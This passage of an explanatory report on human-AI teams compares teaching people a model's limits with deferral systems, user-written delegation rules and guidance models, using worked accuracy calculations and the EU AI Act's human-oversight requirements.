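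| Data about the person | Useful but not essential | Their answers on many cases | How they respond to advice |
| Cost of a new user | A course | New answers, or a rule for the average person | New responses, or advice for the average person |
| Side information | Can affect every decision | Helps only on deferred cases | Can affect every decision |
| Cases the person must see | All | Only the deferred ones | All |
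| Typical failure | People forget, misapply or ignore the lesson | People do worse on deferred cases than their record suggests | People respond to advice differently than expected |

The largest practical difference is how much work people still have to do. With the road images, someone who has taken a course still has to look at all 1,000 images, if only to see whether each was taken at night. A deferral system would send them 400.

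The two approaches also differ in what they require for each new user. In the HotpotQA experiment, Mozannar and colleagues paid people for 20 minutes of work if they took the nine lessons and 10 minutes if they didn't, so the lessons took about ten minutes. Teaching 10,000 users would take nearly 1,700 hours, and some lessons have to be repeated when a new version of the model reverses the advice. But the designers needed no data about the people they taught. To estimate one person's accuracy on night images to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a deferral system needs about 200 of that person's answers on such images, and a similar number for every other group of cases.

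### The case for each

Mozannar and colleagues argue for teaching partly because of accountability, since the law or an employer may require a person to make the final decision. They also point out that one model can serve every expert, since each learns to use it according to their own abilities. A person who makes every decision can also adapt to things the designers didn't plan for, such as by using side information, allowing for a sudden rush of patients, or catching an unexpected error.

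The argument from side information is strong, but how much that information must help depends on how well people follow the rest of the rule. Someone who follows the day-and-night rule four times in five gets about 872 of every thousand images right, while a team whose machine always follows it gets 910. Side information would have to help the person get another 38 right to match that. This seems possible in a clinic with poor records, but less likely when the person and the model are looking at the same photograph.

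The evidence that people notice unexpected errors is weaker. The nine HotpotQA lessons covered only 9 of the 11 topics in the test. On the other two topics, taught people left 47% of the questions to the AI and scored only 43 on those. They scored 96 on the questions they answered themselves, so the questions on these topics were probably easy. There were few of these questions, and the score of 43 has a margin of error of 17 points, but the results don't suggest that people became more careful with the AI on topics they hadn't studied.

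The researchers also warn that an employer could fake the AI's answers during the lessons to make workers rely on it more.

Deferral saves work and doesn't depend on people remembering or following rules. In the HotpotQA experiment, people often didn't follow rules they had written themselves, even when the rules were correct. A machine would have followed them every time, but it would also have kept following them after the person got tired or the cases changed.

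Deferral suits a large, steady stream of similar cases, where someone eventually learns the right answers and the person the model defers to knows little that it doesn't. Onboarding makes more sense if people have to decide anyway, if they often have information the model lacks, or if so many people use the model that nobody can keep a record of each one's mistakes. Training an adviser is an option when people must decide and the designers can change the model and test how people respond to it.

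### A comparison on one task

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned real people to either a course or a deferral system on the same task. The closest is an image-classification simulation in which Mozannar and colleagues compared their lessons with several deferral methods.

| Method | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert's initial habit, no lessons | 91.0% |
| Teaching, 4 lessons | 96.3% |
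| Teaching, 14 lessons | 96.5% |
| Deferral by a confidence threshold | 93.9% |
| Deferral by comparing confidences | 95.5% |
| Deferral with the 2020 surrogate loss | 97.1% |
| Best possible choice on each image | 97.9% |

The best deferral method beat the longest course by 0.6 points, and that course beat the two simpler deferral methods. But the simulated expert learned every lesson perfectly, including exactly which images it applied to. Only half of the real people in the HotpotQA experiment drew the right lessons, so a course taught to real people would probably trail the best deferral method by more.

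The simulation also left out the main advantage of teaching, because the expert saw only the same images as the model. A fair test would need real people who know something the model doesn't, and would need to measure the time they spend as well as their mistakes.

### What European law requires

For some uses, the law narrows the choice. Three articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026.

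Article 4 covers AI systems of every kind. It used to require organisations that supply or use them to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, those organisations have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. A general course on AI might well be enough to comply, although such courses seem to teach people little about where a particular model fails.

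The other two articles, as published by the European Commission, apply to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

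Neither article applies yet. The July regulation postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

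Onboarding fits these duties well because it teaches people a system's limitations. Showing that the teaching has worked is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, notes that there is still no clear standard for when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. One practical test would be to ask overseers to predict which cases the model will get wrong, much as Stringham and colleagues did.

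Neither article requires a person to decide every case, so they don't seem to rule out deferral, although other laws may. But a person who sees only the deferred cases can't override the model on the rest. An organisation could have that person also check a random sample of the cases the model decides. If they checked a tenth of the 600 day images, they would review 460 images instead of 400 and keep some practice on day images.

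The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A deferral system therefore couldn't confirm a match by itself, however high its confidence score.

Altered confidence scores like those Vodrahalli and colleagues tested seem hard to reconcile with the duty to let people interpret an AI adviser's output correctly.

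### When retraining the model makes the team worse

How designers should train a model depends on who will decide when to use it. For example, the traffic-light detector retrained for deferral gets 98% of day images right but only 40% of night images. It raises the team's score from 91% to 92.8% if the person answers every night image.

Now suppose the person makes the right choice between themselves and the detector only a fraction r of the time, both by day and by night. The number of images the team gets right is

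original detector: 910r + 720(1 − r) = 720 + 190r

retrained detector: 928r + 640(1 − r) = 640 + 288r.

If r is 0.7, the team scores 85.3% with the original detector and 84.2% with the retrained one. The two are equal when

640 + 288r = 720 + 190r,

so 98r = 80, and r is about 0.82. Below that, the retraining does harm.

The break-even point is high because the retrained detector gains only 18 images by day but loses 80 at night. Using it at night leaves a person worse off than before, whereas not using it by day only forgoes the gain. Even if the person always used it by day, the retraining would help only if they used it on fewer than 22.5% (18/80) of the night images. In the HotpotQA experiment, the people who learned from selected examples used the AI on 51% of the questions it got wrong. People who used the retrained detector that often at night would do better with the original.

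Giving up accuracy on some cases therefore makes sense when a machine will reliably hand those cases to people. It is risky if people decide when to use the model, unless tests have shown that they choose well. Bansal and colleagues' method of training for team payoff also gives up accuracy on some cases, and the simulated person they trained for always followed the rule. A machine's rule can also be wrong, and a deferral system that sent more than 18% of images the wrong way would have the same problem.

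### Letting people write the rule

A person can also decide in advance where to trust the model and have a machine apply that decision. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* with a model that detects toxic comments. They had already deployed a version of it on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

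In the new arrangement, people choose keywords, and the system reports a comment only if it contains one of them and the model predicts that the comment is toxic. A good keyword picks out comments that the model classifies reliably, whether or not the word itself signals abuse. On Wikipedia, "you" worked well because the model was good at detecting when it was part of an insult, though the word alone would be useless as a sign of toxicity.

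The researchers had 240 people from Mechanical Turk each choose at least ten keywords after searching through comments that contained them. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, on which it was much less accurate. Three groups could see the model's predictions, and two of these also got explanations. A fourth group had no model and reported every comment that contained one of their keywords, as Reddit moderators can with their own tool. People earned a 10-cent bonus for every 100 toxic comments they reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

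The measure of success was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. People's keywords made the model significantly more precise on both sites. The combination was also more precise than keywords alone on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit.

Explanations helped people write rules faster but didn't make the rules more precise. On Reddit, people who saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model chose keywords that, taken together, were less precise than those of people who had no model at all. The list included a common swear word that usually signals an attack when used on Wikipedia but is often harmless on Reddit. Lai and colleagues think the list led people to choose popular but unreliable keywords.

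This approach doesn't depend on people following their own rules, and nobody has to look at every case. Beginners managed it without being told which of the model's predictions were correct. But the rules can't use side information about a particular comment, and a bad rule affects every comment that matches it. Precision also doesn't count toxic comments that the rules miss, so the experiment doesn't show what share of all comments the system handled correctly. The method seems best suited to making many minor decisions like these.

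### Helping people with deferred cases

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, criticize deferral systems for often sending people the hardest cases without help. They also worry that people will rely too much on the machine's decisions in the cases it does answer.

In *Learning To Guide Human Decision Makers With Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) develop an alternative called learning to guide, for models that can read images as well as text. The machine never recommends a decision. It might describe the signs in an X-ray that bear on a diagnosis and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. They train a language model to write this guidance using a small amount of feedback from people.

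A later version, in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), uses a statistical method called conformal risk control, which keeps the expected rate of a chosen kind of error below a set limit. A larger user study is still to come, so there is little evidence yet of how much the guidance helps doctors. The approach also lacks deferral's main advantage, because a person has to decide every case.

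Guided deferral keeps that advantage by giving guidance only on the cases the machine hands over. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes such a system, built on a language model. In a pilot study, every participant was more accurate with the guidance than without it. On average, people with guidance also did better than the language model alone. Whether they changed an answer depended on whether the model was right, and the guidance helped them reach the correct decision even when the model was wrong.

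That is a better result than Bondi and colleagues had with the Serengeti photographs, where showing people the model's guess on deferred cases made them less accurate on average. The tasks were very different and one study was only a pilot, but people may find guidance easier to check than a bare guess.

### Training a model for a user who learns

All of these combinations are designed around people's understanding of the model at the time. Mozannar and colleagues suggested training a model using a prediction of how its users will learn about it. This would combine the two lines of research, because designers would choose the model and what to teach people about it at the same time.

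Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse a simple version of this mathematically. An algorithm chooses which facts about a case a person will see, such as certain medical test results. The person misjudges how important some of these facts are, but learns from repeated experience. The algorithm can show the most informative facts, which the person may misuse at first, or less informative ones that they already understand. It should favour the informative facts more when later decisions count for more, and when the person learns well.

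*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) extends the theory to related facts, where one test result can help to estimate another. It describes learning with a function φ(m), where m is the number of times the person has seen a fact. The function starts at 1, when the person has learned nothing about the fact's importance, and falls towards 0 as their estimate of that importance approaches the truth. For simplicity, the theory assumes that people learn only from results they see directly, not from estimated ones.

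The retrained detector involves the same trade-off. Suppose people choose correctly 70% of the time at first and 90% of the time after enough practice. With the retrained detector, the team would get 11.4 fewer images right per thousand at first than with the original, and 8.2 more after practice. If people needed 1,000 images to learn, the team would have to judge about another 1,400 to make up for the extra early mistakes. If a new version with a different error boundary arrived before then, the team would have done better to keep the original detector.
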